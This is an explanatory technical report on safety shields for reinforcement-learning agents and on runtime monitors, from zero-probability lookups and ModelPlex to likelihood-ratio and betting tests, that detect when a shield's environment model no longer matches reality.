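# Detecting at runtime that a safety shield's environment model is wrong

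## What a shield assumes about its environment

A safety shield restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that a stated safety property holds. The agent may be a robot, a drone, a car's steering program or a video game character. Most research on shields concerns agents that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent may do damage while it learns, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that it will avoid dangerous actions after training. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to learning agents. Shields are attractive partly because they check only the agent's actions, so the agent can be a large neural network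 whose workings are opaque.

A shield needs a model of the environment that describes what can happen after each action and how likely each outcome is. Its guarantee applies to that model. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, for example, the shield keeps permitting the same actions, and its own calculations don't reveal the error. Operators therefore have to check whether the model still fits by observing the system as it runs. This is difficult partly because accidents can happen even when a probabilistic model is correct.

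### How a shield decides

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. Each cell is a state, and the actions are moves north, east, south and west. A southwest wind makes the outcome uncertain, so a drone that heads north arrives one cell north with probability p and one cell northeast with probability 1 − p. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the drone got there, so the state has to include anything that matters for safety.

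The shield also needs a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, in a form that a program can check. These properties are often written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not", such as X ("at the next step") and G ("at every step from now on"). Alshiekh and colleagues give as examples that a water tank never holds less than one litre, and that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. Every violation of a safety property has a finite "bad prefix", a sequence of events after which no continuation can satisfy the property. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a drone that has not yet arrived may still do so. An algorithm turns a safety formula into a small automaton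 that tracks progress towards a violation. Combining the automaton with the MDP gives a larger MDP, in which violating the property means reaching one of a set of unsafe states.

With both ingredients in place, a program called a model checker computes how dangerous each action is. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Python library for this, TempestPy, in which the risk of an action is

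risk(state, action) = sum over next states of P(next state | state, action) × m(next state, h − 1).

Here h is the horizon, the number of steps that the property covers, and m is the lowest probability, over all ways of acting, of reaching an unsafe state in the remaining steps. The risk of an action is thus the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon if the agent takes that action now and then acts as safely as possible. Shields are useful mainly because they look ahead like this. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a cliff, which has to brake long before its situation looks abnormal.

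The last step compares the risk with a threshold. In Pranger and Könighofer's example, the shield permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a horizon of 15 steps is at most 0.05. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it isn't permitted. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield usually falls back on the least risky one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold instead, because in some states every action is risky. Its shield blocks an action when its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set factor.

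Designers who cannot accept any risk build a classical shield, which treats the environment as an opponent that picks the worst outcome the model allows. The shield ignores probabilities, so wrong ones do not affect it, but it can fail if the model leaves out a possible event.

A probabilistic shield can allow accidents even when its model is correct, because a threshold on each action does not bound the total risk. A common type of shield permits a risky action whenever safe behaviour afterwards would keep the danger below the threshold, then permits it again at the next step on the same grounds. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep the total probability of disaster under a limit and never interfere with a safe agent. A shield observes only the path the agent takes, while the total risk also depends on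 what the agent would have done on other paths.

The other feature is the horizon. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested an environment with two 100-step roads, one safe and the other offering a higher reward but liable to end in an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe, although the threshold was 5%. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, 0.0% were unsafe.

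### Where the model comes from

An expert often writes the environment model. TempestPy takes a model written in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that writing one can take considerable effort and expertise. The expert also leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to safety, which can make the model far smaller, and supplies a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. Either step can introduce errors.

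A shield's environment model can also come from observed frequencies. Jansen and colleagues estimated how opponents move in Pac-Man and how other vehicles move in a warehouse by counting how often each one took each path and dividing by the totals. To reduce the data needed, they grouped positions into zones and assumed that an opponent behaves the same way wherever the agent is within a zone.

Probabilities estimated from a limited sample are inexact, and interval models allow for this. An interval model is an MDP that gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The environment agrees with the model if every true probability lies within its range. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action leads to disaster with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the acceptable limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case and blocks the action, whereas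 an optimistic shield assumes the best case and permits it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built from ranges of transition probabilities with shields built from single estimates. They used the same kind of data for both, sampling between 10 and 20,000 transitions for each state and action in three simulated environments, including versions of Pac-Man. The shields built from single estimates frequently missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes. The shields built from ranges met it but earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the ranges from the smallest samples were too wide for any shield to exist. The safety figures are coarse because the experiment used only three random seeds and each evaluation only 15 episodes, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

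A more important limit of the experiment for this report is that the samples and the test runs came from the same simulator. The model's only error therefore came from finite sampling, which the intervals are built to cover. The 95% confidence in the ranges applies to the environment that produced the data, not to one that has since changed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also point out that counts cannot show that an event is impossible. An event with a true probability of 0.3% will be missing from a sample of 1,000 about one time in twenty. They avoid this problem by assuming that the list of possible transitions is known, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

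When the environment reaches the agent as camera images or many continuous measurements, a table of states and counts is impractical, so researchers train a neural network to predict what comes next. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields built on such learned representations generally lack guarantees for a finite amount of data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of these predictive networks, adds that a separate shield is valuable mainly because the planner may be wrong, so it loses much of its value if it inherits the planner's errors. The survey also objects to calling methods "safe" without specifying whether the assurance is a proof about an abstraction, robustness to disturbances of limited size, or a good record on real hardware.

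However the model is obtained, the shield guarantees its stated bound on danger only if the environment behaves as the model describes. Heck and colleagues include this condition when they write that a shield makes decisions safe "(within the assumed model)". Könighofer (2026), in *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, a lecture at the ECOOP programming conference, presented an accurate world model as the method's central assumption. When the condition fails, the proof gives no bound, though the system may still be safe through luck or slack in the design.

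### How a model can be wrong

A mismatch is a difference between the real environment's transitions and those that the shield's model allows. Mismatches come in several kinds:

- A transition occurs that the model rules out. The wind blows the drone west, and the model contains only north and northeast.
- A probability is wrong. The drone drifts off course on 15% of its moves, and the model has 5%.
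- The dynamics change after deployment. The model was right when the car left the factory, and the brakes have worn since.
- The state lacks a variable that matters. The model records a robot's position and speed but not whether the floor is wet.
- A sensor misreports. The camera places a taxiing aircraft on the centreline when it is well to the left.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel et al., 2026) studies a simulated vehicle whose shield keeps the distance to each obstacle larger than the braking distance, m·v² / 2F, where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the braking force. If worn brakes reduce F by a third, the braking distance grows by half, and a shield that still uses the old F will permit an approach from which the vehicle cannot stop in time. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues argue that wider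 margins help only up to a point, because margins wide enough to cover large changes make the vehicle too cautious to be useful. They instead link the shield to the engineers' other models of the vehicle, so that a change in one triggers an update of the shield. This works well for a redesign, but wear that nobody has entered into any model would go unnoticed and can be detected only by observing the running system.

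A shield's model can also be wrong because it omits a variable that affects the dynamics, such as friction or gravity. When that variable changes, the same state and action seem to have different transition probabilities, so no single probability in the model is right. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inferring the hidden quantities from recent transitions.

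Sensor errors break the shield's assumption that it knows which state the system is in. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) takes the dynamics as known and uses labelled data to estimate a range for how often the perception software confuses one state with another. Its guarantee is again conditional, this time on the true error rates lying within those ranges. The paper also notes that an agent that changes its behaviour visits different states, which can raise or lower its overall rate of trouble even if the probabilities attached to each state stay the same. A monitor must therefore treat only a change in those probabilities as a mismatch.

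### The ledge

In an invented example, a robot crosses a ledge in ten steps. Each step is a slip with probability p, independently of the others. The robot recovers from a single slip but falls if it slips twice in a row. In temporal logic, the safety property is G not (slip and X slip), meaning that a slip never immediately follows another slip. The state has to include whether the last step was a slip, because position alone doesn't determine whether another slip would cause a fall. Before each crossing, the shield computes the probability of a fall. It permits the crossing if that probability is at most 0.20 and otherwise sends the robot on a longer detour.

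Let a(n) be the chance of getting through n steps without a fall. There are two ways to do it. Either the first step is not a slip, which has probability 1 − p, and the robot must then survive the remaining n − 1 steps. Or the first step is a slip and the second is not, which has probability p(1 − p), and n − 2 steps remain. Hence

a(n) = (1 − p)·a(n − 1) + p(1 − p)·a(n − 2), with a(0) = a(1) = 1.

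For p = 0.1 this gives a(2) = 0.99, a(3) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.981, and eventually a(10) = 0.920, so the probability of a fall is about 0.08. The robot's builders estimate p at 0.1 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15, which is about as wide as a log of about 150 steps with slips on a tenth of them would justify. But suppose they kept the log in dry weather, and the ledge is now wet and the true p is 0.3.

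| Slip probability p | What it represents | Chance of a fall in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | lower end of the interval | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | the model's single estimate | 0.08 |
| 0.15 | upper end of the interval | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | the real ledge | 0.50 |

The shield permits the crossing, and would do so even if it used the upper end of its interval, because 0.17 is below 0.20. The crossing actually fails half the time.

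The fall probability reaches 0.20 at a slip probability of roughly 0.166. A true p of 0.16 would be a mismatch because it lies outside the interval, but it would be harmless: the fall probability would be 0.19 and the shield's decision would still be correct. Overestimating p is also harmless, or only makes the robot less efficient. A shield that used p = 0.3 for a ledge where the true value is 0.1 would send the robot on unnecessary detours.

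### False alarms, missed detections and delay

A monitor is a procedure that reads the observed transitions and raises an alarm when they disagree with the model, for instance by testing whether slips happen more often than the model allows. Falls are poor evidence of whether the model is right. Even when the model is correct, with p = 0.1, a robot that crosses ten times has a 57% chance of at least one fall, and on the wet ledge, where the model is wrong, the first crossing still succeeds half the time. Slips are better evidence because they happen more often, and most of them do no harm.

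A false alarm is an alarm raised while the model is right. It causes a needless detour or shutdown, and after enough false alarms the operators may stop paying attention. The false-alarm level, α, is the largest allowed probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. This limit is strict because it covers the whole run. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step has a 63% chance of raising at least one within 100 steps, which is ten crossings.

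A missed detection is a mismatch that produces no alarm before the run ends. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a mismatch to the alarm. If the ledge gets wet at step 500 and the alarm comes at step 520, the delay is 20 steps. Lowering α lengthens the delay because the detector needs stronger evidence, which takes longer to collect. Each crossing of the wet ledge carries a 50% chance of a fall, so if the alarm comes only after three crossings, the chance that the robot has already fallen at least once is about 88%.

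## Catching transitions the model says are impossible

The clearest evidence against a model is a transition that the model rules out, such as the drone's move to the west in the previous section. Bad luck cannot explain such a transition, so a monitor that looks for one needs no statistics. If the model is right and the monitor knows the true state, the monitor can in principle run forever without a false alarm. However, it catches only mismatches that produce an impossible transition.

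### Zero probabilities in a discrete model

In an MDP, the monitor looks up the probability of the observed next state after each step, given the previous state and the action, and raises an alarm if that probability is zero. In an interval model, the upper bound on the probability must be zero to raise an alarm, so that every distribution the model allows excludes the transition.

For a classical shield, which ignores probabilities, the lookup checks everything the guarantee depends on. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute such a shield by solving a game in which the model fixes the environment's possible moves. As long as every observed transition is one of those moves, the safety proof covers the run so far. A probabilistic shield's guarantee also depends on the transition probabilities, which the lookup does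 not check.

Learned models are a problem for this check because their data may miss rare transitions, such as the earlier event with a true probability of 0.3%. Suppose a model has 500 state-action pairs, each with one such outcome, and the builders sampled each pair 1,000 times. About 25 of the rare outcomes will be missing from the model. A robot that visits all pairs equally often will encounter a missing outcome about once in 6,700 steps, so the chance of an alarm within 10,000 steps is 78%, even though the environment has not changed since the builders collected the data. The alarm is correct, since the model does lack a possible transition, but the operators want to know whether the shield is still safe, and a missing transition into an ordinary neighbouring cell may hardly affect safety.

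The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count before dividing so that no estimate is exactly zero. The lookup then never flags a transition, even if the drone lands on the far side of the map. Smoothing also gives every action some probability of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose a model has 50 states, ten of them unsafe, and an action led to the same safe state in all 1,000 samples. Adding one to every count gives each unseen state a probability of 1/1,050. If the same is true of every action, each step has about a 1% chance of reaching an unsafe state, which grows to about 13% over 15 steps. No action would then be acceptable under the 0.05 threshold in Pranger and Könighofer's example.

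Adding 0.01 instead of one cuts the 15-step risk to about 0.15%, so the shield is usable again, but the model still has no zero-probability transitions to check. The monitor could raise an alarm for any transition below some small probability, but rare events would then cause false alarms, so it would need the kind of probabilistic test covered in the next section. Interval models have the same problem. If an event never occurred in 1,000 samples, the 95% upper limit on its probability is still about 0.003.

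A zero therefore has to be justified by something other than counts, such as a wall between two cells or the fact that a robot on the ledge can't skip a position. A sensible compromise is to smooth only over the transitions a designer considers possible and keep the other entries at zero. The lookup then tests whether the designer's list of possible transitions is complete.

### ModelPlex and its monitors

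Robots and vehicles have continuous states, such as position and speed, so a lookup table no longer works. Engineers often model them as hybrid systems, which combine a control program's discrete decisions with differential equations for the motion between them. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank as their example. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the water level x and chooses a flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. The level must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The controller may choose any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε litres per second. A larger inflow could overfill the tank before the next measurement.

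A monitor that only checks whether the level exceeds the tank's maximum, m, detects the problem too late, after the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a program can stop and handle an error after it happens, but a physical system can't go back in time. The monitor should instead check that the system still behaves like the model, because the model has been proved to stay safe.

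ModelPlex is a method for deriving that check. Before deployment, a theorem prover called KeYmaera X proves that every run of the model keeps the level within its limits. The prover then turns to another statement, that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the new one. It can't prove this in advance, because the measurements don't exist yet, but it can simplify the statement. It replaces the repeating control loop with a single pass and turns the restriction on the flow into an inequality. It replaces the differential equation with its solution, which for a constant flow is x + f·t after t seconds. What remains is plain arithmetic:

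−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Here x⁺ is the new level and t is the time since the controller's last decision. At runtime, a computer checks the formula by inserting the measured numbers, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. If the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of successive measurements satisfies the formula, the whole run is a possible run of the model, so the proof applies to it.

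This formula is the model monitor, which tests whether the world behaved as modelled. ModelPlex also derives a controller monitor, which runs before the chosen action takes effect and tests only whether the model permits it. For the tank, the controller monitor is essentially the condition on f. The table compares the two monitors when the level is 9 litres, the maximum is 10 litres and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The largest permitted inflow is then 0.5 litres per second.

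| Chosen inflow | Level after 2 seconds | Controller monitor | Model monitor | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.8 | passes | passes | the tank behaves as modelled |
| 0.8 | none, the choice never takes effect | fails | not needed | the controller chose badly |
| 0.4 | 9.5 | passes | fails | the tank leaks |
| 0.4 | 10.2 | passes | fails | the valve lets in 0.6 |

A controller monitor does the same job as a shield, and its alarms are about the agent's choice. Only the model monitor detects a mismatch between the model and the environment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on formal safety rules for self-driving cars, similarly distinguishes whether the model represents real driving from whether the software keeps to the conditions of the verified model.

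In the last row of the table, the alarm comes after the tank has overflowed. To prevent this, ModelPlex adds a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe. If the real flow can differ from the chosen one by up to 0.2 litres per second, an inflow of 0.4 could bring the level to 10.2, so the monitor rejects it and permits at most 0.3. The limit on the deviation is an assumption too. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no controller can guarantee safety if the real system can deviate arbitrarily far from the model between two measurements.

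The model allows every transition that passes the model monitor, but the monitor can also reject transitions that the model allows. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), which uses both monitors with learning agents, defines them in this one-directional way. The monitor can reject allowed transitions because some simplifications make its formula stricter than the model. For example, the formula allows only one pass through the control loop. If the monitor misses a measurement, the next pair of measurements spans two passes, which the model allows but the formula may reject. ModelPlex therefore errs towards false alarms, which is reasonable when a missed violation could kill someone, but it means that a single alarm does not quite prove the model wrong.

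### Reachable sets

Many differential equations have no convenient solution to use in a formula. For these, the monitor can use a reachable set, which contains every state the model allows at the next measurement, given the last state and the action. The monitor raises an alarm if the next state lies outside the set.

Suppose the braking car from the previous section is travelling at 20 metres per second and a measurement arrives every 0.1 seconds. In the model, full braking slows the car by between 6 and 9 metres per second every second. If the model is right, after one interval of full braking the speed must be between 20 − 0.9 = 19.1 and 20 − 0.6 = 19.4 metres per second, and the car must have moved between 1.955 and 1.970 metres. If worn brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, its speed is 19.6, which is outside the predicted range, so with perfect sensors the monitor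 raises an alarm after 0.1 seconds.

Programs that compute reachable sets usually make them somewhat too large, because the exact set is hard to calculate. The monitor can therefore miss a transition that the model forbids. This is harmless if the shield's safety proof uses the same enlarged set, since the proof then covers every state in it. If the monitor uses a larger set than the proof, passing the check does not establish that the guarantee still applies.

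The check also provides no evidence about the brakes until the car uses them. By then, a shield without a safety margin may have let the car come within 33 metres of an obstacle, although the worn brakes need 50 metres to stop it. Even an alarm after a tenth of a second of braking would then be too late. More generally, a monitor can refute the model only for actions that the agent takes.

### Measurement noise and tolerances

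A formula that requires exact equality fails on almost any real system. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a bouncing ball modelled as losing no speed when it hits the floor. A ball dropped from 1 metre should leave the floor at 4.4 metres per second. If it leaves at 3.7, it rises only 0.7 metres, and the model monitor's check fails. Yet the property the model was meant to prove, that the ball never rises above its starting height, still holds, by a wider margin than in the model.

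The remedy is to add the tolerances to the model and prove safety again. Mitsch and Platzer do this for the tank by allowing for a sensor error of up to u, an actual flow up to d times the chosen one, and a clock that runs slow by up to a fraction c. The largest permitted inflow becomes (m − x − u)(1 − c)/(d·ε), where x is now the measured level. With an error of 0.1 litres, a factor of 1.1 and a clock that is 5% slow, the limit in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.39 litres per second. The tolerances make the controller more cautious at every step, even when nothing is wrong. This version also lets the water drain arbitrarily fast, so the leak in the table no longer causes an alarm. That is acceptable if only overflow matters, but not if the operators want to know about leaks.

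Sensor noise also hides gradual changes. If each reading is within Δ of the true value, a monitor that compares two successive readings must accept a transition whenever some pair of true values within those margins fits the model. Mitsch and Platzer show in the 2018 paper that over n steps, the true value may drift from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without an alarm. In their example, an aircraft estimates the speed of another aircraft. The model assumes that speed is constant, but the pairwise check accepts a slow drift.

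The monitor keeps a running range of possible true values. At each step, it shifts the range by the change the model predicts, then discards the values that the new reading rules out. If no value is left, the history as a whole contradicts the model, even if each pair of readings looked fine.

Suppose the braking car's speedometer can be wrong by 0.15 metres per second either way. The model requires a drop of at least 0.6 in each interval, but the difference between two readings can be off by 0.3, so the pairwise check has to accept any measured drop of 0.3 or more. The worn brakes produce a drop of 0.4, so if the sensor error is constant, the check never raises an alarm. A monitor that keeps the range is certain to raise one once the car has braked for more than 0.3 seconds. The shortfall grows by 2 metres per second every second, so by then it exceeds the largest possible error of 0.6 (0.3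 from the two readings and 0.3 from the margin the monitor allows for them).

All of this assumes that the sensor error never exceeds its limit, but real noise often has no firm limit. If errors follow a normal distribution and the designers set Δ at three standard deviations, 0.27% of readings fall outside it, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 readings does is 93%. Not every such reading will trigger an alarm, but an alarm no longer proves a mismatch. Mitsch and Platzer rely on separate software to remove faulty readings first. That software must be designed carefully, because a reading that looks like a sensor fault may be the first sign that the environment has changed.

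Discrete models have this problem too. An object near the border of two cells can seem to jump back and forth, and if the model treats the object as fixed, each jump counts as an impossible transition.

### Environment assumptions in reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a control program from a logical specification. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes such a specification as assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the program must meet under those assumptions. A common form is Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic for which synthesis is comparatively fast. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", so if the environment breaks an assumption, the specification no longer requires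 anything of the program.

Both assumptions and guarantees can contain safety parts, which must hold at every step, and liveness parts, which must hold again and again. The safety assumptions describe the permitted transitions and play the same role as the nonzero entries of an MDP. In an example from Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, a robot has to get from an assembly area to a loading area through an aisle, while an obstacle stands in a separate walkway. The specification assumes that the obstacle doesn't move, which in the notation of the previous section is

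G (obstacle in walkway → X obstacle in walkway).

After every step, their monitor checks each safety assumption against the previous state, the robot's action and the new state, and returns the ones that are false. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, this assumption fails immediately, before the robot has left the assembly area. The returned assumption also shows the operators what was wrong, which a bare alarm would not.

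Meng and Kress-Gazit tested the monitor on a real robot that carried a cup between tables. The monitor detected that someone had moved a stone to another table, and that the cup had become empty on the way although the specification allowed this only at one table. Each time, the robot stopped its current action and the software then repaired the specification, as described in the section on rebuilding the shield. The test was easy for the monitor because a motion-capture system tracked the objects and a person typed in the state of the cup, so there were few perception errors.

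No finite observation can refute a liveness assumption. Kress-Gazit and Torfah use the example of an arbiter, a program that grants two processes access to a shared resource. It must eventually answer every request, but it may not grant access while an outside signal is off. If the signal can stay off forever, no program can meet both requirements, so the designer assumes that the signal is on infinitely often. Even after the signal has been off for a million steps, it could come on at the next step and infinitely often after that, so the assumption could still be true. A safety assumption, by contrast, fails permanently at a particular step, when the environment completes a "bad prefix", just as an agent does when it violates a safety property.

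A designer can replace the liveness assumption with a deadline, such as "the signal comes on at least once in every 50 steps". This is a safety assumption, so any violation occurs at an identifiable step. It is also stronger than the original, so a harmless delay of 60 steps now counts as a violation.

The gap matters less for a shield because a false liveness assumption usually hinders progress, whereas a false safety assumption can cause an accident. In GR(1) synthesis, the safety parts define which moves each side may make, and the liveness parts define which goals the program must keep reaching. If a robot waits for an obstacle that never leaves the aisle, it fails to do its job, but it doesn't collide with anything.

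### Why the ledge never triggers an alarm

The wet ledge makes slips three times as common, but the only outcomes are still a slip or no slip, as in the model. Every transition the robot makes has a positive probability under the model, so the lookup never fires, however often the robot slips. The interval model has the same problem because it also allows both outcomes at every step.

The check would fire if the robot slipped twice in a row and stayed on the ledge, because the model treats two slips in a row as a fall. That mismatch would mean the environment is safer than modeled. The dangerous mismatch changes only how often permitted events happen, so a monitor can detect it only by comparing the frequency of slips with the model's probabilities.

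## Testing transition probabilities with a likelihood ratio

The usual way to judge whether the robot slips too often is to compute a p-value, the probability, under the model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose the builders decide in advance to look once, after 50 steps. If the model is right and the slip probability is p = 0.1, the robot slips ten or more times in 2.5% of such runs, so an alarm at ten or more slips keeps the false-alarm rate below α = 0.05.

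But the robot may fall several times before step 50, so the builders will want to check after every step. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less. Two slips in the first three steps are enough to trigger it, and so are three in the first eight. On a dry ledge, this monitor raises a false alarm in 9% of runs within 20 steps and in 13% within 50. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and in a long enough run one is certain to occur.

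Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) explain in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that an ordinary p-value is guaranteed to be valid only at a time chosen independently of the data. A monitor stops when the data look bad, so it needs an anytime-valid test, whose error bound covers every step at once.

### The sequential likelihood ratio

Abraham Wald published such a test in 1945 for data that arrive one at a time. It compares the model with an alternative, a specific guess at what the environment might be doing instead. After each observation, the test multiplies a running score by the probability of that observation under the alternative, q, divided by its probability under the model, p:

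Λₙ = [q(x₁)/p(x₁)] × [q(x₂)/p(x₂)] × … × [q(xₙ)/p(xₙ)].

In an MDP, both probabilities depend on the previous state and the action. The score starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

For the ledge, suppose the model's slip probability is p = 0.1 and the alternative is 0.3. A slip multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a step without a slip multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.778. A fall at the start raises the score from 1 to 9, which isn't enough to trigger an alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when the number of slips in n steps reaches 2.2 + 0.186n, which means three slips by step 4, six by step 20 or twelve by step 50. The single test at step 50 needed only ten slips; this monitor needs two more because it checks at every step. On a dry ledge, it raises a false alarm within 20 steps in about 2% of runs.

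Wald's original test also stops and accepts the model when the score gets very low. A shield's monitor drops this lower limit because the ledge may get wet later. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) studies this one-sided test, which must keep to the false-alarm level and eventually reject a wrong model with probability 1.

### Wealth and fair bets

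The score can also be interpreted as a gambler's money. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) illustrates this with a coin that is either fair or lands heads three times in four. A gambler who suspects the coin is biased can bet on each toss at odds that are fair if the coin is fair. Setting the payoff to the likelihood ratio gives 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for heads and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for tails. The average payoff is then 1 if the coin is fair and 1.25 if it is biased.

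*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor whose wealth starts at 1. Before each step, the monitor fixes a payoff e(x) ≥ 0 for every possible next state x, and after the step it multiplies the wealth by the payoff for the state that occurred. A bet is fair if its expected payoff under the model is at most 1. The ledge bet is fair because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.778 = 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

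A transition with probability zero under the model can have an infinite payoff, because it adds nothing to the expected payoff. The previous section's lookup for impossible transitions is therefore a special case of a betting monitor.

Wealth is also informative before it reaches the alarm threshold. Koning (2026), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, argues that a wealth of e should count as a rejection of the model at level 1/e. On that reading, a fall at the start of a run brings the wealth to 9 and rejects the dry model at level 0.11. Koning advises against reducing the wealth to alarm or no alarm, since that discards evidence.

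### Why the false-alarm bound holds

Suppose the model is right, and imagine that the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. Not betting counts as a fair bet, since it pays 1 whatever happens. A fair bet never raises the expected wealth, so after n steps the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the alarm has sounded by then, the wealth is at least 1/α. Otherwise it is at least 0, because no payoff is negative. Hence

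1 ≥ E[wealth after n steps] ≥ (1/α) × P(alarm within n steps),

and the probability of an alarm within n steps is at most α. This limit is the same for every n, so it also applies to the probability that the alarm ever sounds. The result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Statisticians call a wealth process of this kind a test supermartingale.

The proof only requires each bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far, so the bound still holds if the agent keeps learning and the shield keeps overriding it. The bets can also depend on earlier steps, as long as the monitor fixes each one before it sees the outcome. Kurečka and colleagues checked the bound on 148 combinations of environment and model in which the model was correct, with 300 simulated runs of 10,000 steps for each. With α = 0.05, every monitor had a false-alarm rate below 5% in every combination.

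### How long the alarm takes

Wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition, and the average logarithm of the payoff determines how long the alarm takes. On the wet ledge that average is

0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln 0.778 = 0.154 per step.

The alarm goes off when log-wealth reaches ln 20 = 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.154 ≈ 20 steps at the average gain of 0.154 per step. The time varies widely, with 28% of alarms coming within 10 steps and 62% within 20. Twenty steps are two full crossings, and the robot has only a 25% chance of completing both without a fall. On the dry ledge, log-wealth falls by an average of 0.116 per step, so wealth typically shrinks. The expected payoff is still exactly 1 because a few lucky runs reach very high wealth.

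A bet with a high expected payoff can therefore still be bad. A bet that pays 10 for a slip and 0 otherwise is fair under p = 0.1 and has an expected payoff of 3 on the wet ledge. But the first step without a slip reduces the wealth to zero, and after that the monitor can never raise an alarm.

If the alternative is the true distribution, the average growth equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

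KL(q‖p) = sum over x of q(x) × ln(q(x)/p(x)).

Sethi and colleagues prove that this quantity limits every one-sided test, whether or not it uses a likelihood ratio. The expected time to an alarm is at least ln(1/α) divided by the divergence, minus a correction that doesn't depend on α. The correction disappears when the steps are independent, as on the ledge. Any valid test that is sure to eventually detect a slip probability of 0.3 therefore needs at least 19.5 steps on average. The likelihood ratio needs slightly more, because the slip that triggers the alarm usually carries the wealth past 20.

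In a model with many states, Sethi and colleagues weight the divergence in each state by how often the environment is in that state. If only one cell in twenty is wet and the robot visits all cells equally often, the log-likelihood ratio grows a twentieth as fast, and the alarm takes about 390 steps. A stricter false-alarm level adds much less delay. Lowering α from 5% to 1% raises the threshold from 20 to 100, but when every cell is wet, the delay only rises from 20 steps to 30.

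Maximising the average logarithm makes sense for a long run, but Koning objects to treating it as the right goal everywhere. Suppose the robot has ten steps left. A bet that pays 20 if the robot slips at least four times in those steps, and 0 otherwise, is fair, since the chance of that is 1.3% on the dry ledge. On the wet ledge it raises an alarm in 35% of cases, compared with 28% for the likelihood ratio. In the other 65% it loses all the wealth, so it is only suitable if monitoring ends after those ten steps.

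### Why not to test a single learned model

So far, the monitor has tested whether p is exactly 0.1. But the builders estimated 0.1 from about 150 steps, so the true value on the dry ledge is almost certainly not exactly 0.1. Kurečka and colleagues point out that testing a single learned model is uninformative, because its builders are already nearly certain that it is wrong.

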